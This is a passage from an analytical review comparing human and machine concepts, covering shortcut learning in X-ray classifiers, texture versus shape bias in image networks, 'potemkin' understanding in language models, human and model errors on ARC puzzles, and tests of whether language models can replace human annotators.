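Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861. Their network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. On X-rays from a single hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. The network had therefore learned something about pneumonia, but less than the combined score suggests.

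A second network, trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. But most other parts of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital.

An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because researchers usually test the network on a random part of their collection that they set aside before training. The test X-rays then come from the same hospitals in the same proportions, so the hospital predicts pneumonia as well in the test as it did in training. To demonstrate this, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same number of patients and the same overall rate of pneumonia, but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals.

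| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | Score on new X-rays from the same hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital an X-ray came from became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on the same-source test but no better, and probably worse, on the Indiana test. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two tests in the lower rows is too large to be due to chance.

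Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In its training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A learner could therefore sort the pictures by shape, size or position, and new pictures of the same kind couldn't show which rule it had adopted, which is a practical form of Goodman's "grue" problem. When the researchers moved the stars and moons, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned their positions.

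Animals and people take shortcuts too. The review describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls but were actually smelling the paint. A student who memorises a chapter may do better on a multiple-choice exam than one who understands it. People recognise objects faster against a familiar background, but they depend on the background much less than networks do. Evidence for a difference in kind therefore has to show that networks use features people wouldn't use, or that they fail where no person would.

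### Shape against texture

The best-known evidence of this sort concerns shape and texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They used a program to combine an object with a texture, making, for example, a cat with elephant skin. The program adjusted a picture until a network's responses matched the object's layout and the texture's surface statistics.

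The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images. They used only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly, so each network could recognise the cat and the elephant skin when they appeared in separate pictures. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions.

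The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

For example, a network that names the shape of 300 images, the texture of 500 and something else for 400 has a shape bias of 300/800, or 37.5%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) had lower ones: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that a cat with elephant texture is "an elephant to CNNs, and still a cat to humans".

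Texture could be a shortcut too. The study also tested networks that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of a cat. Choosing from 1,000 labels, these networks included the right one in their top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet therefore has little need to learn overall shapes.

### Objections to the experiment

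Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three faults in the cue-conflict experiment. The supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of shapes, so a network that follows them isn't necessarily following texture. These textures fill the background as well as the object, so the texture's category takes up more of the picture. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

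Separate evidence supports the complaint about backgrounds. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks' shape-bias scores rose when researchers removed the background texture, even though the shapes stayed the same.

Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a feature from relying on it. A network might follow texture when texture and shape conflict, but still recognise a cat well in an ordinary photograph after the texture of its fur is smoothed away. To measure reliance, they suppressed one feature at a time in 800 photographs. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt smaller parts as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that kept most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey.

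Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of each photograph. They chose from a list of written names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept. For example, people correctly identified 97% of the original photographs and 74% of those with the finer shuffling, so they kept 76% of their original accuracy.

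| Feature disrupted | People | ResNet-50, older training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXtV2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 65% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older ResNet-50 relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. The finer shuffling left the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should still have recognised the objects. But shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which may have interfered with recognition. The evidence from the texture filter is weaker, because the filter left about half of the texture, by the researchers' own measure.

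The result gives more reason to doubt the name "texture bias" than to doubt that people and older networks differ. When texture was reduced, the older ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost only 2%. Both experiments suggest that the network depended on small-scale detail more than people do, whether we call that detail texture or local shape.

The modern networks are much closer to people, and CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, is almost indistinguishable from them by this measure. But the measure compares averages, so CLIP and people could have failed on different photographs. The researchers also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, and such clear pictures may not be representative.

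### A more reliable test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise the more basic problem that people often can't identify the textures in cue-conflict images. They asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a sample of images. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two judges. The 95.9% human preference for shape may therefore be partly due to people not recognising the textures.

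Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias formula. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%, although the first network hardly recognises either. A network's shape bias can also rise just because it gets worse at recognising textures. Restricting the labels can make a network look more human than it is. If its first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test without rabbits records the answer as "cat". Firestone makes the opposite complaint, that a short list of labels can make a network look less human than it is.

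Their alternative benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate pictures. Its 6,000 pictures cover 20 categories, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. People agreed much more about these pictures, with a kappa of 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

The benchmark measures a network's sensitivity to each feature by where the right label comes in its full ranking:

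sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the right label)

If the right label ranks first for one picture, second for another and fourth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + ½ + ¼)/3, or about 0.58. A network's texture preference is its sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of its two sensitivities.

By this measure, the ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, so it responds about equally to texture and shape. The cue-conflict test gives 0.77 for the same network. The new benchmark also gives more believable results for different kinds of training. Methods designed to make networks use shape increased their preference for shape, whereas adversarial training had no significant effect. On the cue-conflict images, adversarial training appeared to increase shape preference more than those methods did.

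But an even balance on this benchmark doesn't show that ResNet-50 sees as people do. The shape and texture pictures come from different categories, so the balance depends partly on whether, for example, hourglasses are easier to recognise than strawberries. The human study measured how recognisable the pictures were, not whether people prefer shape or texture, so it gives no human figure to compare with ResNet-50's 0.49.

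### Changing the training

Changing how networks are trained greatly changes which features they use, which we would not expect if they differed from people because of how they are built. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the originals. Burgert and colleagues also compared two versions of ResNet-50 with the same design, and modern training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the finer shuffling.

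The features a model relies on also depend on the subject of its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that the same design generally relied more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images. This makes sense, since fields and housing estates have characteristic patterns but no standard outline.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a network in a way closer to human experience. Newborns see a blurred world with little colour and can't detect faint contrasts. The researchers used studies of human vision from birth to age 25 to degrade the network's training pictures in the same ways. As training went on, the pictures became sharper, gained colour and included fainter contrasts. In one version, each pass through the pictures represented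 two months of life.

A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 63% of test pictures correctly. The researchers trained three versions with different settings for the simulated development. The version most focused on shape reached 0.90, within the range they give for people. A compromise version reached 0.83 but lost about four percentage points of accuracy. The third reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

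The development of contrast sensitivity mattered most. In a separate comparison, simulating it alone raised the shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, whereas simulating only the development of sharpness raised it to 0.41. Networks that saw the same kinds of degradation in random order developed less shape bias, so the order of the pictures also contributed.

Human vision depends on early experience too. Lu and colleagues mention that some children born with cataracts have lasting difficulty recognising how the parts of things are arranged, even after surgery. Their simulation only roughly models infancy because the network, unlike a baby, learned from labelled photographs. But it shows that a network can acquire a near-human preference for shape without a new design or more pictures.

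### Models that combine pictures and language

Vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, fall between ordinary classifiers and people in how much they rely on shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked a range of these models to choose a label for each cue-conflict image. The models' shape bias was between 52.9% and 73.8%, compared with 96% for people. Asking for a short description instead of a label made little difference on average.

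Language may explain only part of the improvement over ResNet-50. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with the help of language relied much less on texture than ordinary ones. However, Gavrikov and colleagues found that most models scored about the same as the image-processing network inside them, so much of their preference for shape existed before a language model was attached. That network had usually learned from captions, but captions may not be necessary, since Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone.

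Lu and colleagues tested later vision-language models on scenes that contain a large hidden shape, such as buildings arranged to form the outline of an animal. GPT-4o identified the shape in 15% of the pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%, although the instructions were to look for one. All the vision-language models in these two studies are several generations old.

### What a removable difference shows

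The same network design can have a shape bias of 0.34 or 0.90 depending on its training, so a low score is not a fact about machines in general. The intermediate scores also suggest a difference of degree. Children aged four to six have a shape bias of about 0.88 by Lu and colleagues' figures, so the network most focused on shape would not stand out among people on this measure. People can understand shape, texture and a metal token, so these experiments don't support the claim that machine concepts have inexpressible content. The non-robust features behind many adversarial examples are a better candidate for such content.

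But a network can match people on one measure and remain unlike them on others. A ResNet-50 trained on images in the style of paintings has a high shape bias, yet it found only 14% of the shapes hidden in pictures of scenes. Lu and colleagues found that it represented those pictures mostly by scene, not by hidden shape. Apparently it had learned to ignore misleading textures without learning to combine the parts of a large shape. Even the network with the simulated childhood found only 36%.

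Gavrikov and colleagues describe picture generators such as Imagen as the only models known at the time to have a human level of shape bias, yet Imagen's errors were less consistent with people's than people's are with each other. Simulated development didn't remove the weakness to adversarial examples either. It raised a network's accuracy under one strong attack from 11% to 39%, but the network still misclassified most of the altered pictures.

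Researchers can also instruct vision-language models to look for particular features, without retraining them. Gavrikov and colleagues tried instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image", and had another language model search for wordings that worked better. Different instructions produced shape biases from 49% to 72% with little effect on accuracy, and it was often easier to move a model towards texture than towards shape. The models could follow the instructions to some extent, but no wording brought them to the human level of 96%. That figure comes from people given neutral instructions, so it doesn't show how far the same wording would move a person.

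## Do language models misunderstand concepts as people do?

Researchers can ask a language model to explain a concept and to apply it, then check whether the explanation and the use match. In people they usually do, so a student who explains that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can normally recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams depend on this match, and that language models often lack it. If models explain concepts correctly and then misapply them in ways no person would, their concepts are alien in structure.

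### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues treat each interpretation of a concept as a function, *f*, over all the texts relevant to that concept. For the concept of a haiku, these include poems and proposed definitions. The function gives each text a 1 if it is valid under that interpretation and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The interpretations that people can have form a set, *F*ₕ, and every member of it except *f*\* is a human misunderstanding.

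A keystone is a smallest set of cases, *S*, that exposes all of these misunderstandings:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

Suppose people understand haikus in only three ways. Some understand them correctly, some believe the middle line has eight syllables, and some think any three-line poem is a haiku. The table shows which poems each group would accept, and which poems would be accepted by a model with an interpretation no person has.

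| Syllables in the poem | Correct | Believes in 5-8-5 | Accepts any three lines | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5-8-5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4-9-2 | no | no | yes | yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. The model also rejects it, but then accepts the 4-9-2 poem. That poem is a potemkin, a case the model gets wrong despite passing the keystone. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

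A person who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables makes predictable mistakes. Their haikus all have an extra syllable in the middle line, and their definition explains why. A model might define the form correctly but write one haiku with eight syllables in the middle line and another with six, and nobody could predict either mistake from its definition.

The framework implies that a keystone is a valid test for a model if models can interpret a concept in exactly the ways people can. This condition is stricter than necessary. The test could still be valid if models lacked some human misunderstandings, or had new ones that the keystone detects. But without some assumption about how models can misunderstand, a good exam result shows only that a model will probably do well on more questions of the same kind.

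### Seven models and 32 concepts

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 12 literary techniques, nine game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all now several generations old. The researchers themselves marked 94.2% of the models' definitions correct.

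The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, writing new ones under extra constraints (for instance, an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity"), and editing texts (for instance, filling in the missing part of a haiku). The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share so that a model guessing between "yes" and "no" would score 1.

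| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong | Range of rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 to 0.52 |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote text that didn't rhyme. When asked about that text, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme.

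A teacher might want more than a definition before deciding that a student understood. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer keystones, which required a correct definition and correct answers to several classification questions. Models that passed were only modestly better at answering ten further questions correctly.

The researchers also tested whether the models held consistent but mistaken ideas of the concepts or contradicted themselves. They asked each model to write examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked it separately whether each one was an example. On a scale where 1 again means chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each contradicted itself about three times in ten. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, scored 0.04 and 0.03, so language models can avoid such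 inconsistency. But consistency didn't guarantee correct use, since DeepSeek-R1 had one of the two highest potemkin rates for editing.

Self-contradiction fits poorly with the framework, which assumes that each model has one interpretation. If a model's answer changes with how a question is asked, no single function describes its concept. People also contradict themselves, but mostly about borderline cases.

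In a more general test, models answered a question from a standard set of exam questions, wrote related questions, answered those and marked their own answers. Claude, for instance, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but rejected this answer when marking it. The models also marked answers into which they had been asked to introduce a subtle error. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, where 1 is again chance level. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may fail to notice its own mistakes. However, the models were instructed to accept an answer only if its reasoning was also completely correct, so some rejections may reflect strict marking. A model may also have failed to introduce a real error, and then been marked wrong for accepting a correct answer.

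### Whether people would pass

No people did these tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues address the worry that people might also fail them by giving selected examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. The examples are persuasive about the errors they show, but they don't establish what share of all the errors were of this kind.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, also objects to the missing human baseline. It adds that students can memorise definitions they can't apply, and that doubling the rates makes the results look worse. To compensate, it halves all three rates, although only the classification rate had been doubled. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and speculates that people would make fewer such errors.

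That guess is plausible for haikus but less so for some other tasks. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to write a game theory example, whereas no model failed more than 27% of the time with psychological biases. One of the game theory tasks was to fill a three-by-three table with the players' payoffs, without repeating a number, so that it had a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. Many people who can give that definition would probably make a mistake when filling in the table.

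Classifying biases has a different problem, which is that some of the cases were probably borderline. The models had to decide, for instance, whether a Reddit poster was showing "naive cynicism", and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. On a borderline case, a competent person could disagree with that majority. For six of the seven models, the potemkin rate for classification was highest on biases, so borderline cases may account for a good part of the total.

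There is also direct evidence that people can state a rule and misapply it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) describes an earlier finding that people who could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still said it was "less even" than 400.

If the mistakes about 798 are slips that don't affect how a person interprets "even", then a model's slips should be excused for the same reason. If they are part of the person's interpretation, then stating the rule is not a keystone for "even number", because some people state it correctly and still make mistakes. Either way, researchers need to know how people perform before they can call a model's error a potemkin.

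Studdiford and Lupyan also gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People answered correctly 79% of the time, but when stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% of people were right. Overall, people were right about 71% of the time. A second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so inattention is not the whole explanation. But some of these answers may have been reasonable guesses about what the writer meant, since writers usually mention a stove for a reason.

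Many of the models erred on the same scenarios. Gemma-4-12b matched people best, with a correlation of 0.89 between its accuracy and theirs across 22 kinds of question. Switching off parts of this model that responded to the particular things in a scenario, such as stew or coffee, reduced its resemblance to people much more than switching off parts that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of". Its human-like errors therefore came from attending to details that shouldn't matter, and people may make them for the same reason. More capable models resembled people less. GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time and differed from people largely by avoiding their mistakes.

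### Few misunderstandings and many variants

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that human misunderstandings are few and follow patterns. This seems to conflict with the estimate by Marti and colleagues that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning.

Both can be true, because "few" is relative to the number of possible interpretations. Marti and colleagues' 36 two-choice questions allow 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, patterns of answers, and thirty variants would be a tiny fraction of them. Thirty variants also wouldn't make a keystone impossibly long. If only one is correct, each of the other 29 must differ from it on at least one case, so 29 well-chosen questions would always be enough.

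But the more variants of a concept people hold, the less likely a single question is to rule them all out. Two people could define "penguin" in the same words and still disagree about what penguins are like. A keystone could still exist despite this variation, but a definition is a doubtful keystone unless researchers have checked how people who can give it go on to use the word.

The framework also assumes that every concept has one correct interpretation. That is reasonable for concepts with agreed definitions, such as a haiku or a Pareto-optimal outcome, but not for "chair" or "justice", where competent people draw the boundary in different places. For those words, it would be fairer to count only a model's mistakes on clear cases as potemkins.

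### Newer models and invented rules

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 32-concept test on 2026 models, but related tests suggest that there is still a gap between stating and using a concept. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) concludes that models can tell when a technical term appears in the wrong context, but they often miss when a definition is incomplete and reject some correct definitions.

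*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) extended the potemkin test to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Besides solving the puzzles, models had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five other pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

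The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles. They passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of them, and on 1% to 8% of 50 newly made puzzles. Some of this drop would occur even if the models were good at each task, since a solver with a 90% chance of passing each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. But other evidence suggests that the models' grasp of the rules was fragile. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten new versions of the tasks for each of 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything, and it failed at least one version for 15 of the 20.

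Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model wrote a correct program but answered another task wrongly, the program's output matched that answer only 21% of the time. This figure mostly follows from how the researchers selected the cases, because a correct program's output will nearly always differ from a wrong answer. It does show that the models were seldom applying some other rule consistently.

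These errors would be potemkins if people who could write the rule as a program didn't make them, but the researchers ran no formal study of people. They also mostly used settings that limited how long the models could reason. The wrong answers that models accepted most often were ones that people had made or devised. On the new puzzles, models accepted between 47% and 71% of these, and other people might well have found them convincing too.

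### The form of human and machine errors

To judge whether machines make the kinds of errors people make, researchers need a large collection of human errors on the same problems. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used a collection of answers that more than 1,700 people gave to ARC puzzles. After removing answers that looked like misclicks or copies, they had 6,261 different wrong grids.

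They then looked for a mistaken rule that could have produced each wrong grid. For each puzzle, they started with a program that carries out the correct rule, and a language model proposed changes to at most eight lines to try to produce the wrong grid. They ran each changed program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong grid, allowing a few stray cells to differ in larger grids.

In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead, a rule that works for the first two examples but not the third. Like the belief that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, this is a specific mistake that can be used to predict other mistakes.

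The table compares people with two language models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, on the 400 puzzles that both people and machines attempted.

| | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 81% | 72% | 51% | 25% |
| Errors reproduced by a changed program | 53% | 51% | 54% | 59% | 63% |

About half of people's errors and half of the models' errors therefore look like small changes to the right rule. We don't know how often the method could reproduce an arbitrary wrong grid, which weakens this result. The method also typically found two different programs for each human error, so it identifies rules that could have produced an answer but not the one a person used.

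Both people and models tended to oversimplify. The method favours simple rules, because it can replace lines of a program but can't make it longer. To allow for this, LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers. For the puzzles in the table, the programs behind human errors were on average 19% shorter than the originals, compared with 5% for correct answers. The machine programs showed the same tendency, more strongly when GPT-OSS-120B ran at lower reasoning effort.

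People and models also shared their most common type of error. They applied the right operation but based it on the wrong feature, for example by choosing the red shape for its position instead of its rarity. This type made up about 45% of the human errors that the method could reproduce, and between 43% and 64% of the machine ones. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the errors into types, and it was right about three quarters of the time on test cases with known answers.

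To look for subtler differences, the researchers trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine ones by the operations that each changed program added or removed. As with Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the score is based on random pairs. Here it is the chance that a classifier, given a machine error and a human error on the same puzzle, correctly picks which is the machine's, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69. They did somewhat better when the machine was less accurate than people (0.68 to 0.77). When the machine was more accurate than people, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

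The classifiers relied on many weak clues. For instance, machine errors more often involved an extra arithmetic step, and human errors more often left out a single drawing or colouring step. But counting operations is a crude way to describe an error, and the scores come from only 56 puzzles, so a low score doesn't show that human and machine errors are the same.

The rules that solvers state suggest a difference that such counts could miss. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, compared the rules that people and three models gave for similar puzzles. People were much more likely to describe the grids in terms of objects. Models mentioned objects even less when their rule fitted the examples but wasn't the intended one, whereas people showed no such drop.

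### Where the errors fall

The errors are similar in form, but people and models tend to make them on different puzzles. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by how often each group solved them. The rank correlation was 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, and 0.49 to 0.82 among the models.

These findings are compatible because a person and a model can make the same kind of error on different puzzles. For example, both might respond to a difficult puzzle by keeping the part of the rule they have found and ignoring the rest. If the person does this on puzzles with long sequences of steps, and the model on puzzles with oddly shaped objects, their errors will look alike but rarely occur on the same puzzles.

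People and models could find different problems hard for quite superficial reasons. People saw the grids as coloured pictures, whereas the models handled them as rows of numbers, so a model may need many comparisons to find a reflection that a person sees at a glance. LeGris and colleagues suggest a deeper cause, that people and models may be inclined to try different rules first. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

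The comparison of forms also leaves out many of the puzzles on which people and models differ most, because it used only the 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models sometimes got wrong. When people nearly always solve a puzzle that models fail, there are few human errors to compare with the models' errors. Xu and colleagues' comparison of wrong labels for distorted photographs had the same limitation.

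The gap between the correlations is probably smaller than it looks. Three of the four machine rankings come from the same model at different levels of effort, so we would expect them to be similar. The study also lacks the proper baseline, a comparison between two groups of people. Two such groups might not agree perfectly either, particularly if only a few of them had tried each puzzle.

The correlation between people and machines is sometimes higher. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, also from 2025, reports a correlation of 0.75 between the accuracy of people and of vision-language models across a range of geometric concepts. This may be partly because the models received the same pictures as people, but averaging over whole concepts also tends to raise correlations by removing the quirks of individual items. The models did worst on the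 concepts that took people longest, so both found much the same concepts difficult.

The location of errors matters for keystones because examiners choose questions that expose the mistakes students make. A model could pass such an exam and then make an ordinary, human-looking mistake on a question the examiners left out because no student who had passed would get it wrong. That mistake would still be a potemkin by the definition of Mancoridis and colleagues.

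## Is agreement at the human level enough?

One argument holds that a machine has a human concept if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. We say that two people share the concept of a chair if they give the same answer about 97% of the things that might be chairs. If the same standard should apply to machines, a machine that also agrees with people about 97% of them has the concept too. It may seem unfair to treat the machine differently from a student, who gets credit for understanding after passing an exam that left out most of the questions the examiners could have asked.

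The best defence of the argument is that any stricter rule may disqualify some people. A rule that allowed no mistakes about clear cases would exclude people who think 798 is odd. A rule that required the usual answers about the colours of animals, such as flamingos, would exclude many people blind from birth. We would still say these people know what even numbers and flamingos are. Anyone who wants a stricter rule for machines has to explain why it shouldn't apply to people, or accept that some people fail it.

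### The alternative annotator test

Researchers already use a similar standard to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators, the people who label texts or pictures for a study. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for making this decision. It claims only that a model that passes can do an annotator's job, not that the model shares the annotators' concepts.

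At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The researchers then leave out one person at a time and check whether that person or the model agrees more with the others. Suppose Ann, Ben and the model call a comment hostile, and Cat doesn't. If the researchers leave out Cat, the model does better because it matches both Ann and Ben, while Cat matches neither. If they leave out Ann, she and the model tie because both match Ben but not Cat.

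For each person, let *m* be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and *h* the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. A statistical test then checks whether the data support

*m* > *h* − ε

The number ε is an allowance in the model's favour, made because a model costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled ones and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it meets the condition for at least half of the annotators, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

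On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of instructions. Success depended on the exact question. With pictures of skin lesions, the models passed on features such as the number of colours but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

A model can also pass the test without telling the items apart well. In one collection, people rated summaries and gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, the only model that gave the top score nearly as often, passed the test for consistency. Yet its ratings across the whole collection had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's ratings. Calderon and colleagues propose an adjustment for lopsided ratings like these.

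They also prove that, when the answers are categories, the best possible judge always gives the annotators' majority answer. If the annotator left out also gave that answer, the two tie. If not, everyone who gave the majority answer is among the remaining annotators, so the judge matches more of them than the left-out annotator does. Such a judge never does worse than any annotator on any item, although possibly no annotator always gives the majority answer.

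A later version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), works even when different people label different items. It draws three human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement among the three before and after. By default, a model passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. The test often needed only about 100 items. Across 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, the model passed in 71 with standard instructions and in 95 with the instructions that suited it best. In 49 of the 71, agreement was higher after the replacement.

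### Twelve clear errors

A machine can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still lack the human concept. Suppose that people and a machine sort 1,000 items. People all give the same answer on 900 clear items, but on each of the other 100, which are borderline, 80% give one answer and 20% give the other. Two random people then agree on an average of 68 borderline items (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or 968 items in total. The machine gives the majority's answer on every borderline item, so it agrees with a random person on an average of 80 of them. But it gets 12 of the clear items wrong, so its average total is also 968.

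| | Items on which two people agree | Items on which the machine and a person agree |
|---|---|---|
| 900 clear items | 900 | 888 |
| 100 borderline items | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 968 | 968 |

The machine makes 12 errors that no person makes, yet it agrees with people exactly as often as they agree with each other. It agrees with people unusually often on borderline items, where either answer is acceptable, and this offsets the errors. Cohen's kappa would not reveal the difference between the machine and people either if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

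We expect people who share a concept to disagree mostly about borderline cases, and the total number of disagreements doesn't show which cases they disagree about. A defender of the sufficiency argument could say that 12 errors in 900 are too few to matter, but we would not judge a person that way. If someone with good eyesight and plenty of time called 12 ordinary armchairs ostriches, we would doubt that they understood one of the two words, even if they judged borderline cases such as bar stools sensibly.

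The machine would very probably pass the alternative annotator test. With three annotators, the one left out does better than the machine on about 12.8 of the 1,000 items and worse on about 12.8 others, so *m* and *h* are equal. With a handicap of 0.1, a sample of 100 items should be enough for the machine to pass, and such a sample has nearly a 30% chance of containing none of the 12 errors. With the same handicap and a very large sample, the machine could get about 110 of every 900 clear items wrong and still pass.

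Omar and colleagues' test is stricter here because its margin shrinks when people rarely disagree. By the same arithmetic, it would allow only about 16 clear errors. The machine with 12 could still pass, but showing that it was within the margin would probably take thousands of items.

For studies in which differences of opinion matter, Omar and colleagues describe a variant that also fails a model for making the annotators agree too much. Here, with enough items, the variant would perversely pass the machine with 12 clear errors, because that machine leaves agreement unchanged. Without those errors, the same machine would reduce disagreement among three annotators by a quarter and fail.

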